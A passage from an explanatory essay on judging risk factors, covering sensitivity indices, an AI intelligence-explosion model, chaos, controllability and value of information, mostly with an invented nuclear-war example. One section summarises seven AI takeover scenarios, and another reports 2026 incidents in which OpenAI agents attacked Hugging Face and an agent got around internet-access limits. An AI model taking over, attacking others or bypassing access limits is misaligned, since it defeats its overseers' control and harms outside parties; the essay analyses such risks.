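Variance-based sensitivity analysis avoids the problem by letting all the inputs vary over their whole ranges. Variance measures how spread out the results are, as the average squared distance from their mean. The mathematician Ilya Sobol' showed how to divide it among the inputs and their combinations. If Y is the result and x one of the inputs, two of his measures are:

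first-order index of x = Var(E[Y | x]) / Var(Y)

total index of x = 1 − Var(E[Y | every input except x]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | x] is the average result once x is known. The first-order index is the share of the variance we would expect to remove by learning only x. The total index is the share we would expect to remain after learning everything except x.

In the small example, the probability of war has a mean of 0.004 and a variance of 0.000027. If the analyst learns that there will be no crises, no uncertainty about that probability remains. If the analyst learns that the chance of a crisis is 0.4, the probability of war is still either 0.001 or 0.013, with a variance of 0.000036. The average remaining variance is 0.000018, so learning about crises removes a third of the original variance. By symmetry, learning about false alarms alone also removes a third. The last third is due to the interaction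 between the two inputs, since it disappears only when the analyst knows both. Each input therefore has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3.

The difference between the two indices shows how much of an input's influence depends on the other inputs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which applies the method to image-recognition models, interprets a large gap as a strong interaction and a total index near zero as a sign that the input is unimportant. A low first-order index alone doesn't justify dismissing an input, because the input may matter a great deal in combination with others. First-order indices add up to at most 1. *Sensitivity analysis-guided model reduction of a mathematical model of pembrolizumab therapy* (2025), which studies a model of cancer treatment, explains that total indices add up to at least 1, and to exactly 1 only if there are no interactions. Calculating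 a separate index for every combination soon takes a lot of computation, since six inputs have 63 combinations, so analysts often use only these two.

### An example from AI forecasting

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports such an analysis for a possible risk factor, a software intelligence explosion. This is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI systems that do AI research, without any growth in computing hardware or human staff. In Tadepalli's model, it requires AI both to take over more kinds of research task (capability) and to do more work per unit of computing on the tasks it can already do (efficiency). Unless capability grows, the tasks that only humans can do limit progress. But growing capability spreads a fixed stock of computers over more and more tasks, so efficiency has to grow too.

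Each condition requires a return above 1. The return to efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, or 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. The central estimate of the return to capability is 3.45. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of draws, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges span only the published evidence.

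The growth rate of efficiency has a first-order index of 0.45. The other five inputs, taken as a group, have an index of 0.24. Tadepalli doesn't give total indices, but the draws are independent, so the total index for efficiency growth must be 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. Subtracting the first-order index leaves 0.31 for its interactions with the other inputs. Fast efficiency growth can't produce an explosion where capability lags, and 15 per cent of draws had no explosion even in the fifth with the fastest efficiency growth.

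The effect of a policy depends on the same interaction, because the smaller of the two returns sets the pace. At the central estimates, efficiency has the smaller return, and lowering it by about 6 per cent would prevent an explosion. Lowering the return to capability would not even slow the eventual acceleration unless it fell by more than two-thirds. Tadepalli's suggestion that regulators concentrate on efficiency therefore depends on efficiency having the smaller return, as it does in 80 per cent of draws. Where capability has the smaller return, the same reasoning favours concentrating on capability.

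As with the nuclear model, a factor can rank low as a source of uncertainty and still be a necessary cause. The growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete scores 0.00 because its range is fairly narrow and capability is rarely the bottleneck, yet if that growth stopped, there could be no explosion in the model. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which might be one of the biggest obstacles.

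Treating a first-order index as a measure of influence also assumes that the inputs are independent. When inputs are correlated, an input with no influence on the result can still have a high first-order index because it predicts another input that does have influence, just as panic buying predicted war through its link with crises. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) tries to distinguish inputs that matter to the structure of a system from those that only predict the result.

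### Seven stories of AI takeover

All these methods vary the numbers within one model, but people may disagree about the model itself. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that for catastrophic AI risks, both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters are disputed. One response is to treat each scenario as a set of background conditions and examine the factor's effect in each.

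In 2021, Sammy Martin compared seven scenarios in which AI systems with undesirable goals come to make the most important decisions about the future. He looked at the decisions people would have to get wrong, the strength of the competitive pressure to keep deploying AI despite the danger, the capabilities the AI would need, and how far short-term fixes could correct its behaviour.

| Scenario | What happens | Role of competitive pressure |
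|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | One system rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes over | May explain why someone built it, but hardly matters afterwards |
| Flash economy | Several systems take over production within months | Discourages governments from interfering |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | People gradually hand over control to systems that pursue poor measures of success | Fairly strong, though few disasters give warning |
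| Another (outer) alignment failure story | People patch each failure until the systems seize control | Somewhat weaker, since people try harder to fix things |
| Production web | Automated companies use up what humans need to live | Very strong, since the danger is obvious |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Systems that seek influence strike when society is vulnerable | Strong, since deployment continues despite serious damage |
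| Soft takeoff to decisive advantage | One project gets far enough ahead to defeat everyone | Drives a race for military or economic dominance |

The effect of competitive pressure depends on the speed of the takeover and on when someone acts to reduce that pressure. In the slow scenarios, danger builds up over years, and competitive pressure is the usual explanation for why people don't stop. In the brain-in-a-box scenario, nobody has time to stop, so easing competition after the system is running would achieve nothing. It could still help beforehand, if the race would otherwise lead someone to build the system carelessly. The flash economy is a partial exception among the fast scenarios, because the systems bring such large benefits so quickly that governments have a strong incentive to leave them alone.

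The assumptions can substitute for one another. If competition is weak and people decide sensibly, a successful takeover requires an AI that is more capable and harder to correct. Martin adds that a scenario is less plausible if it requires many separate decisions to go wrong, and more plausible if it would happen whichever way those decisions went. In Woodward's terms, a takeover that would happen either way is insensitive to human choices.

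Martin thought short-term fixes could even go from helpful to harmful, depending on the conditions. If fixes work on AI systems at every level of capability, people can correct problems as they arise. If fixes never work, early accidents may frighten people into slowing down. The worst case may be in between, where fixes work well enough to build confidence and then fail on the most capable systems. On this view, making AI slightly easier to patch could increase the danger. This argument also depends on background conditions. Where competition is fierce, early accidents may not slow anyone down, and they may weaken the institutions that would have to respond.

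Several of the slow scenarios assume that people respond inadequately to warning signs, and some real warning signs appeared in 2026. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that an agent got around limits on its internet access in September, and that OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use by its most capable models. Pausing work at its own expense counts against the simplest version of the assumption, that developers ignore warnings. But the second incident came about ten weeks after the first, and a series of repairs that each last only until the next failure would fit the fourth scenario in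 the table quite well.

### Properties that raise risk robustly

Nobody knows which scenario will occur, but researchers can look for factors that matter in most of them. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* sets out such a programme for the Center on Long-Term Risk. The programme aims to find properties of AI systems that would "robustly" make them more likely to contribute to suffering on an astronomical scale by starting or escalating conflicts.

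Spite is Taylor's main example, since a spiteful system gains from its rival's losses whatever the dispute is about. Other candidates are vengefulness, a taste for risk, and an inability to find solutions that benefit both sides. Some are hard to separate from useful traits. For example, a tendency to punish wrongdoers too harshly resembles the willingness to enforce rules, which can deter conflict. Training a system to resist exploitation might also make it more punitive.

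The word "robustly" has to cover both the direction and the size of a factor's effect. Spite probably raises the risk in nearly every setting where it has any effect, but the size of the increase depends on the setting, because a spiteful system with no power and no rivals can do little harm. Taylor also thinks technical work on these properties is most likely to make a difference in misaligned systems, since an aligned system would want to remove a trait its operator disliked.

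Taylor admits that researchers can't simulate a conflict between powerful AI systems well enough to test their predictions about it, and may never be able to. They can check whether a measurement predicts behaviour across the settings available, and whether it still does so after small changes, such as different wording. In one set of experiments, Maxime Riché trains models to act selfishly in a game where selfishness prevents cooperation, then tests them in games where selfish players might do better by cooperating. If the models' behaviour changes with the game, a measurement from one game won't reliably predict behaviour in the others. If it stays the same, there is better evidence that the measurement applies more widely, though all the games have lower stakes than a real conflict.

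### Averaging or preferring robust effects

One common way to turn a list of effects into a decision is to weight each effect by the probability of its background conditions and add the results. Another is to prefer an action that does reasonably well under every set of conditions.

They can disagree. Suppose the chance of a crisis is 0.02 with probability 0.5, 0.2 with probability 0.4, and 0.6 with probability 0.1. The average effect of better sensors is then

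0.5 × 0.00015 + 0.4 × 0.0015 + 0.1 × 0.0045 = 0.001125

Suppose that preventing accidental explosions at weapons depots would cost the same as the sensors and lower the risk by 0.0008 however likely a crisis is. The sensors would lower the risk by more on average across background conditions, but they might lower it by only 0.00015. Someone who wants a good result under all background conditions would therefore choose the depot work.

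Averaging is the right rule for someone who wants to minimise the probability of war and trusts the weights. But 40 per cent of the sensors' average comes from a background with a one-in-ten chance. If that 10 per cent probability were assigned to the calmest background instead, the sensors' average would fall to 0.00069 and the depots would have the higher average. Where the weights are guesses, an analyst should report how much they can change before the choice changes.

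In AI risk, the weights usually have to be guessed. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely different scenarios were to have been the cause. On average, the respondents gave 16 per cent to a brain-in-a-box superintelligence and 34 per cent to the two parts of "What failure looks like". If easing competition prevented half of the slow catastrophes described in "What failure looks like" and none of the fast ones, it would prevent 17 per cent of all AI catastrophes through those scenarios alone. The half is an invented figure, and the survey dates from around 2021. Someone who put most of the weight on a fast takeover would get a much smaller figure by the same reasoning.

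Averaging can also hide a factor that raises risk in some circumstances and lowers it in others, as great-power tension and short-term fixes for AI may do. Such a factor isn't negligible even if its average effect is zero, because an action limited to the right circumstances could do a lot of good.

Preferring robust effects makes sense when nobody can defend the weights and an action might do serious harm. But the rule gives too much influence to backgrounds in which little is at stake. The sensors do worst when crises are rare, and the risk of inadvertent war is then only 0.0013. Buying the sensors when crises turn out to be rare leaves that risk 0.00065 higher than improving the depots would have. If the depots are improved instead and the chance of a crisis turns out to be 60 per cent, the risk is 0.0037 higher than it would have been with the sensors, a difference nearly six times as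 large.

The rule is also reliable only if the list of backgrounds is well chosen. Adding a far-fetched background can make an action look fragile, and leaving out one where the effect differs can make it look robust. An effect may also look robust because all the listed backgrounds share an assumption. For instance, every row of the sensor table assumes that forces stand ready to launch on warning.

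It therefore makes sense to start with the average effect and then look at the effect under each background condition. If these effects all have the same sign and all beat the alternative, the choice doesn't depend on the background. If the ranking changes between realistic backgrounds, the choice depends on how much weight each background gets, and a funder should state the weights it is using. If the sign changes, nobody should try to influence the factor everywhere until they can tell where doing so would be harmful.

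## Checking whether the factor can be controlled

Controllability is how reliably a feasible action moves a factor in the intended direction and keeps it there. In the invented example, ending crises between the rivals would lower the ten-year probability of inadvertent nuclear war by 0.003, the same as ending serious false alarms. But false alarms are easier to control, because a government can reduce them by buying better sensors and has no such direct way to end crises.

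A factor is hard to control when its value depends on many small things that no one can keep track of. Whether a crisis happens, for example, may depend on a pilot who strays over a border, a mistranslated remark or an official who has slept badly. This problem is different from having an effect that varies with background conditions, as the effect of the sensors does. The effect of readiness to launch on warning also depends heavily on background conditions, namely how often false alarms occur, but each side's leaders could change their own side's readiness tomorrow by giving an order.

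### Sensitive dependence

Around 1960 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz was running a simplified model of the weather, with 12 variables, on an early computer. Motter and Campbell (2013), in *Chaos at fifty*, recount that he wanted to repeat part of a run, typed in some numbers from an earlier printout and went for a coffee. An hour later the machine had simulated about two months of weather, and the new results looked nothing like the old ones. The computer was working properly. The printout had rounded the numbers to three decimal places, and the resulting differences had roughly doubled every four simulated days:

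error after t days = initial error × 2^(t/4)

Rounding to three decimals introduces an error of at most 0.0005. Doubling every four days, an error of that size exceeds 1 after 11 doublings, or 44 days, which fits Lorenz's recollection that all resemblance had gone by some time in the second month. Halving the initial error would have delayed this by only four days.

This behaviour is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Two histories that start almost identically diverge exponentially, although nothing in the model is random. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic nonperiodic flow*, found it in a much simpler system and considered what it meant for very long-range weather forecasts.

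The real atmosphere seems to behave similarly. Lorenz (1972) reported in *Predictability* that small errors in the broad weather pattern double in about three days. Errors in fine detail, such as the positions of single clouds, double within hours and start to disturb the broad pattern after a day or so. Even a great effort that halved the errors in fine detail would therefore extend a forecast by a few hours at most.

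In the same talk, Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He left the question open, partly because he did not know whether so small a disturbance could cross the equator. But he pointed out that if a flap could cause a tornado, it could equally well prevent one. He proposed that over the years such disturbances do not change how often tornadoes occur, and at most change the order of weather events.

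A campaign against crises has to lower their probability over the decade. If diplomats defuse one dispute and the same pressures produce another a year later, they have delayed a crisis but hardly changed that probability. But unpredictable events can have fairly predictable averages. Lorenz thought that weekly rainfall might be predictable further ahead than the full weather pattern. Likewise, it may be possible to estimate how many crises a decade will bring, and even to make them rarer, without being able to predict when the next one will start.

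Sensitive dependence also makes it hard to learn whether an action worked. Lorenz noted that if we disturb the atmosphere and watch what follows, we never find out what would have happened otherwise. Similarly, if a decade of diplomacy passes without a crisis, we don't find out whether there would have been one without the diplomacy.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

A factor can be predictable without being controllable. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, for example, but can't change when they happen. Less obviously, a system can also be controllable without being predictable, as Lorenz's equations show.

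Lorenz's 1963 equations describe a layer of fluid heated from below and cooled from above. With his other settings fixed, the fluid's behaviour depends on a number r, which rises with the heating. When r is below 1, the fluid comes to rest. Above 1, it can circulate steadily. Beyond about 24.7, the steady circulation becomes unstable, and at 28 the motion never repeats itself. Nobody could predict for long which way the fluid will be turning at r = 28, but anyone who controls the heating can stop the motion by reducing r below 1.

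Sometimes we can control a chaotic system without removing the source of the chaos. Such a system has infinitely many possible repeating motions, but they are unstable, like a pendulum balanced upside down. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed that small, repeated adjustments to one of the system's settings can hold it on one of these motions. The method works from measurements, so the controller does not need to know the system's equations. Physicists soon made it work in a laboratory. The system's sensitivity helps, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* attributes to the mathematician John von Neumann the prediction that we would learn to predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones.

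Feedback control offers little reassurance about world politics, because it requires frequent measurements, a setting that the controller can adjust, and corrections that arrive before the error has grown. Someone who wants to make crises rarer over a decade may see only one or two, and will learn the result of each adjustment years later, if ever. Leaders inside a crisis are better placed to use feedback, since they can talk, watch the response and talk again within hours. The direct line between Washington and Moscow made such corrections faster without anyone having to predict the next crisis.

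### The value of control

Decision analysts define the value of control as the most that a decision-maker should pay an imaginary wizard to set an uncertain quantity in the best possible way. They calculate it by working out how good the situation is with and without the wizard and taking the difference. Shachter and Heckerman, in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, credit the idea to James Matheson, who published it in 1990.

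Suppose a government would pay $1 billion for each 0.001 reduction in the probability of inadvertent war. Eliminating crises would be worth $3 billion to it, and so would eliminating serious false alarms. Unless a real project has useful side effects, these figures are also upper limits on its value, because partial control over a factor can't be worth more than perfect control. The government could therefore reject, without further study, a $4 billion proposal to prevent inadvertent war by reducing crises.

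A high value of control doesn't justify a project, though. Matheson and Matheson (2005), in *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, describe real interventions by their purity and their quality, where quality is a number from 0 to 1 that allows for imperfect control. They introduced quality to prevent bad advice in cases where perfect control would be worth a lot but slightly imperfect control would be worth little, which may be true of crises.

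Shachter and Heckerman also distinguish controlling a variable from controlling how it depends on something else. Suppose a shop uses a forecast of demand to decide how much stock to buy. Forcing the forecast to read "high" would be useless, since it would then carry no information. The owner wants to control how the forecast depends on real demand. Similarly, switching off every sensor would reduce the probability of a false alarm to zero, but the government could no longer detect a real attack. The government should want to control how alarms depend on attacks, which is harder than controlling the number of alarms.

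### When the direction is uncertain

No wizard is available for crises, so suppose that a diplomatic programme can shift their probability by 0.02, from 0.20 to either 0.18 or 0.22. On the false-alarm route, each unit of crisis probability is worth 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, so the shift changes the risk of war by 0.015 × 0.02 = 0.0003. If the programme moves crises in the right direction with probability p, then

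expected saving = p × 0.0003 − (1 − p) × 0.0003 = (2p − 1) × 0.0003

At p = 0.5, the expected reduction in risk is zero. At p = 0.6, it is 0.00006, which is a fiftieth of the reduction from ending crises and a twenty-fifth of the reduction from better sensors. Diplomacy would then be a better investment than the sensors only if it cost less than a twenty-fifth as much. Even if the programme were certain to help, it would reduce the risk by only 0.0003.

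Good and bad results can differ in size. A failed summit might humiliate one of the leaders and raise the probability of a crisis by 0.06. The expected reduction in risk at p = 0.6 would then be 0.6 × 0.0003 − 0.4 × 0.0009 = −0.00018, and the programme would be worth starting only if p were above 0.75. The treaty that helped inspire Japan's bioweapons programme suggests that well-meant agreements can increase the risks they were meant to reduce.

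A programme is worth much more if it can be stopped when it is making things worse. Suppose again that the shifts are equal and p = 0.5, but that the diplomats could tell after the first of the ten years whether they were making things worse, and could then stop with no lasting damage. If crises are equally likely in every year, the bad case adds only a tenth as much risk, and the expected reduction in risk is 0.5 × 0.0003 − 0.5 × 0.00003 = 0.000135. Without the option to stop, the expected reduction would be zero, and even at p = 0.6 it would be less than half as large. But the diplomats need some sign of success that appears within a year, and the absence of a crisis in one year is very weak evidence when crises are this rare.

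### Side effects, reactions and drift

An action can move its target in the right direction and still fail because of its other effects. Shachter and Heckerman call an intervention direct if it affects other things only by changing its target. Their examples of interventions that aren't direct are a software upgrade that fixes old bugs but introduces new ones, and a horror story in which a man wishes on a monkey's paw for wealth and gets it through his son's death. In both cases, a map with a single arrow from the action to its target would make the action look better than it was.

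Suppose the diplomatic programme lowers the probability of a crisis to 0.18, but the calmer mood leads both governments to postpone maintenance on their radars. If the chance of a serious false alarm in a crisis rises from 0.30 to 0.34, the risk on this route becomes 0.18 × 0.34 × 0.05 = 0.00306, slightly more than the 0.003 it was before.

Other people may also react. India carried out five nuclear tests in 1998, and Pakistan replied with six of its own. India had to weigh any security it gained from an openly declared arsenal against the fact that its neighbour now had one too. The people an action is meant to protect may also react. If leaders trust the better sensors more and become twice as likely to launch when an alarm reaches them, the risk on the false-alarm route is 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.003, which is no lower than before the sensors were improved. A smaller reaction would leave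 part of the gain. An analyst should therefore ask who would notice the change, how they would want to respond, and how large their response would have to be to cancel it.

Finally, a factor may return to its earlier state after it has been changed. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. The agreement had changed the factor, but maintaining the change required governments to keep supporting the agreement when their leaders changed. The second foot-and-mouth leak from the British laboratory is a smaller example of the same failure.

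If drift halves the benefit of the diplomatic programme every two years, the average benefit over the decade is about 28 per cent of its initial size, so a programme certain to work would save about 0.000084 instead of 0.0003. The diplomats could repeat the programme whenever the benefit fades, but the cost then has to include every repetition. An action that is hard to undo, such as dismantling equipment, avoids much of this loss. It also gives up the option to stop, so it suits cases where the direction of the effect is not in doubt.

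### How far ahead people can forecast

All these estimates require someone to judge where a factor is heading. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has collected much of the evidence on how well experts do this. Collins's *Expert Political Judgment* describes Tetlock's first large project, which ran for almost 20 years. Experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes of a political or economic question, such as whether a government would gain, keep or lose strength at the next election. They struggled to beat people from other fields and, on several kinds of question, a simple extrapolation of how often such things had happened before. Accuracy was lower for forecasts further ahead, but the main project tested only forecasts of up to five years.

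*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts from a small side project, in which 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 made predictions for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 candidate states was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts on a topic if they had worked or written on it.

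They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. They compared the forecasters with a rule that gives every case the same probability, equal to the proportion of cases in which the event later happened. This is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known that proportion in advance.

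| Question | Years ahead | Same probability for every case | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders and secession | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders and secession | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders and secession | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

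Experts on nuclear weapons forecast well even 25 years ahead. On average, they gave a probability of 72 per cent to the countries that went on to declare and test a weapon, and 9 per cent to the rest. Non-experts gave 52 and 13 per cent. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders, where errors grew with time about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons.

This is evidence against the view that nobody can see more than a few years ahead in politics, but it is limited. The good result on nuclear weapons depends on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a fair chance, and they acknowledge that this made a good result more likely. Forecasters answered in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65 per cent of all answers were zero. The study therefore can't show whether anyone can tell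 a 1 per cent risk from a 4 per cent risk, and work on catastrophes often depends on such differences.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next ten years, the experts on nuclear weapons put it at 5 per cent on average, and the others at 13 per cent. Nobody used one in that time, so the experts scored better, but a single nuclear war would have reversed the ranking. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the true yearly risk over the period could have been 5 per cent or a billion times less, and nobody can tell which because history happened only once. The two groups' estimates for the next 100 years hardly differed, at 40 per cent for the experts and 42 per cent for the others.

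Old forecasts about technology are often hard to score. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a post from the large grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, cites a 1975 forecast that a satellite relay system would handle data "at gigabit rates" by 2000. That leaves open how many gigabits, and whether a single test would count. The post also cites a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. The real figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was only a few per cent too high, but population is easier to forecast because it changes slowly, and easier to score because statisticians count it everywhere. Open Philanthropy notes that many long-range forecasts are too imprecise to judge, and that agencies may have stopped collecting the relevant statistic by the time a forecast falls due. We therefore have little basis for trusting or dismissing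 a claim about what technology will look like in 25 years.

None of this evidence shows whether anyone can control a factor. The forecasters predicted events, but not how a summit or treaty would change them. Someone could have correctly predicted that Pakistan would test a weapon without knowing how to prevent it. One far-sighted forecaster in 1997 worried about South Asia and North Korea because sanctions seemed too weak to stop them. Good forecasts still make a factor easier to prepare for, even if no one can control it.

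### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think nobody can tell whether any action will do good overall. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman used this argument against consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best results. Almost anything people do changes when others meet and conceive children, if only by minutes, and so changes who is born. Those people affect who is born after them, and the effects continue for as long as there are people. The results we can foresee are a tiny part of the total. Lenman argued that if the total decides which action is right, we have almost no idea which actions are right.

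The usual reply is that the unforeseeable results cancel out in expectation. Holding a summit might lead to a tyrant being born in 200 years, but not holding it might do so too. Lenman distrusted this reply because it treats possibilities as equally likely merely because we have no reason to favour one of them. That rule can give different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities.

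In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves defended the reply for cases like the tyrant, but argued that there is a harder kind of case, which she called complex cluelessness. Sometimes we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no way to weigh them. For example, saving children from malaria may change the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments don't mirror each other, so we can't assume that they cancel.

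Great-power diplomacy looks like a complex case. Talks may clear up misunderstandings, but they may also tempt one side to test how much the other will now tolerate, or lead governments to neglect their defences. Someone who has considered all this may be unable to settle on p = 0.5 or any other single number. If every value from 0.4 to 0.6 seems defensible, the expected saving could be anywhere between −0.00006 and 0.00006.

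One response is to choose a best guess anyway, because people have to act and refusing to choose is also a choice. Someone who settles on 0.52 then has a weak reason to go ahead, which the next argument they hear could reverse. Another response is to keep the whole range and accept that, as far as this effect is concerned, neither acting nor holding back is a mistake. The second response seems more honest about crises, and it helps people focus on actions whose whole range lies on one side of zero. The sensors reduce the risk as long as leaders become less than twice as likely to launch on an alarm, which is much easier to judge than whether a decade of diplomacy raises or lowers the risk.

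A sceptic can correctly object that a ten-year limit on the outcome merely ignores the distant future. The sensors will also change who is born, and they may shape later politics in ways that nobody can weigh, but the limit excludes those effects by definition. To justify the limit, someone who cares about all future consequences also has to argue that avoiding a nuclear war is good in the long run. Most people will find that plausible, but it is an additional premise. Still, the objection applies to every option, including doing nothing, so it is no reason to target crises rather than false alarms.

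### When nobody can steer the factor

A government that can't make crises rarer can still watch for them. Suppose monitoring warns commanders of half of all crises early enough to bring in extra staff, who explain odd signals faster and so halve the chance of a serious false alarm. This reduces the risk by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.003 = 0.00075, more than 12 times the reduction from the diplomatic programme at p = 0.6. Warnings of crises that never come would lead to some unnecessary night shifts.

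Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose looking for groups of early-warning signs that each correlate strongly with the long-run danger but only weakly with one another, so that each adds new information. They expect the most useful forecasters to be people who keep revising short-range estimates, and argue that even one to five years of foresight could save many lives. Their paper lays out a plan for forecasting tournaments but gives no evidence that the signs will work. They warn that watching a sign helps only if it precedes the danger and shows what could be done about it.

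Preparation requires even less foresight. A government can write one set of rules for calm periods and another for crises, and practise both. If the crisis rules halve the chance that an alarm leads to a launch, they are worth 0.0015, as much as the sensors. This works without anyone predicting a crisis, as long as people recognise one when it arrives and follow the rules under pressure.

Acting further along the causal map may be even better. Ending launch on warning would remove the whole 0.003, even if crises stayed as frequent as before. But it blocks only one route from crisis to war. Leaders can also start a war deliberately during a crisis, and neither better sensors nor slower launch procedures would prevent that. If deliberate war is a large part of a funder's concern, crises remain an important factor even though nobody yet knows how to control them.

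## Estimating what research on the factor would change

A government that can't make crises rarer may still want to know how likely they are, because their likelihood could determine what else it should buy.

### Perfect information

Suppose, in the invented example, that the chance of a crisis during the decade is either 0.02 or 0.38, and that the two values are equally likely. The average is still 0.2. Sensors that halve serious false alarms would lower the ten-year probability of inadvertent war by 0.00015 in the first case and 0.00285 in the second. A rival programme costs the same and would lower that probability by 0.001 in either case, but the government can afford only one programme.

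| | Crisis probability 0.02 | Crisis probability 0.38 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better sensors | 0.00015 | 0.00285 | 0.0015 |
| Rival programme | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Better of the two | 0.001 | 0.00285 | 0.001925 |

Without research, the government should buy the sensors and expect a reduction of 0.0015. If it could first learn the true crisis probability, it would buy the rival programme in the calm case and the sensors in the other, and expect a reduction of 0.001925. The value of perfect information is the difference, 0.000425.

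No real study can be worth more than a certain answer to the same question, so this figure is an upper limit. A government that would pay $1 billion for each 0.001 reduction in the probability of war should pay at most $425 million to find out how likely crises are.

The knowledge is worth nothing if the rival programme saves only 0.0001, because the sensors are then the better purchase in both cases, or if the rival saves 0.003, because the rival is then better in both. The knowledge is worth most, 0.000675, when the rival saves 0.0015 and the two options look equally good beforehand. A funder should therefore look for research that bears on close choices, and can skip research on choices that are already clear.

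### Imperfect information

Real studies are sometimes wrong, so an analyst values one by working out what the government should believe and buy after each possible finding. The analyst then averages the expected outcomes, weighted by how likely each finding is, and subtracts the outcome the government would expect from choosing now.

Suppose a study gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whichever crisis probability is true. If it points to 0.02, there is still a 20 per cent chance that the truth is 0.38, so the sensors would save 0.8 × 0.00015 + 0.2 × 0.00285 = 0.00069 on average, and the government should switch to the rival. If it points to 0.38, the sensors would save 0.00231 on average, and the government should buy them. Following the study would save an average of 0.001655 across the two findings, so the study is worth 0.000155, a little over a third of the value of perfect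 information.

A study that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because the government would buy the sensors whatever it found. Even if the study pointed to 0.02, the sensors would still save 0.00123 on average. A study could change the purchase only if it were right more than about 69 per cent of the time.

Weak studies can be valuable together. Two independent studies that are each right 65 per cent of the time would be worthless separately. But if both pointed to 0.02, the chance that they were correct would be about 78 per cent, and the government should switch. The pair is worth about 0.000066, but an analyst who valued each study separately would reject both.

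Waiting for an answer also reduces the benefit. Suppose both programmes start to work as soon as the government pays for them, and crises are equally likely in every year. If a perfect answer takes a year to arrive, nine-tenths of the benefit remains, 0.9 × 0.001925 = 0.00173, which is still more than the 0.0015 from buying sensors today. If it takes three years, only 0.00135 remains, and the government would do better to buy the sensors at once.

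The finding is also valuable only if somebody acts on it. If officials are already committed to the sensors, and there is only a one-in-five chance that they would change their minds if the evidence supported switching, even perfect information is worth only 0.000085.

### Reading the answer from a map

Sometimes a diagram is enough to show that information has no value. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a proven test for influence diagrams, which are causal maps that also include a decision, the facts known to the decision-maker, and the results the decision-maker cares about. The test covers a single decision and facts that the decision doesn't affect. Such a fact has no value if the other known facts and the decision together d-separate it from every result the decision can influence, which means that they block every path between the fact and those results.

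For example, figures on panic buying might be useful to a government that doesn't know whether there is a crisis, because panic buying can be a sign of one. Once the government knows, the figures add nothing, however accurate they are.

An open path shows only that knowing the fact would have value for some set of probabilities that fits the map. With the rival programme at 0.0001, the path from the crisis probability to war is still open, but the knowledge is worthless. The map can therefore rule out a research project before anyone estimates a probability, but justifying a project requires those estimates.

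### Information about global catastrophes

The $425 million ceiling depends on how much the government will pay for a lower risk of war. Any such price is hard to defend when a war could kill a large part of humanity. In *Value of Global Catastrophic Risk (GCR) Information* (2017), Anthony Barrett, who worked on the nuclear model, proposed valuing research by how much it would improve the cost-effectiveness of reducing risk, so that nobody has to convert lives into dollars. He illustrated the method with nuclear war and with impacts from asteroids and extinct comets.

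To apply the same approach to the sensors, suppose each programme costs $100 million. With present knowledge, the government pays about $67 million for each 0.001 reduction in the probability of war. With free and perfect information, it would pay about $52 million. Research would therefore increase the risk reduction per dollar if it cost less than about $28 million. This limit applies when the government could otherwise spend the research money on reducing risk at the same rate as the sensors do, which is why it is far below $425 million.

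Barrett acknowledged that real research would not provide perfect information, but thought imperfect information could still be very valuable. Extending the calculation to every catastrophic risk and every possible remedy is much harder, because it requires estimating both how large each risk is and how well each remedy works.

### Conditional Trees

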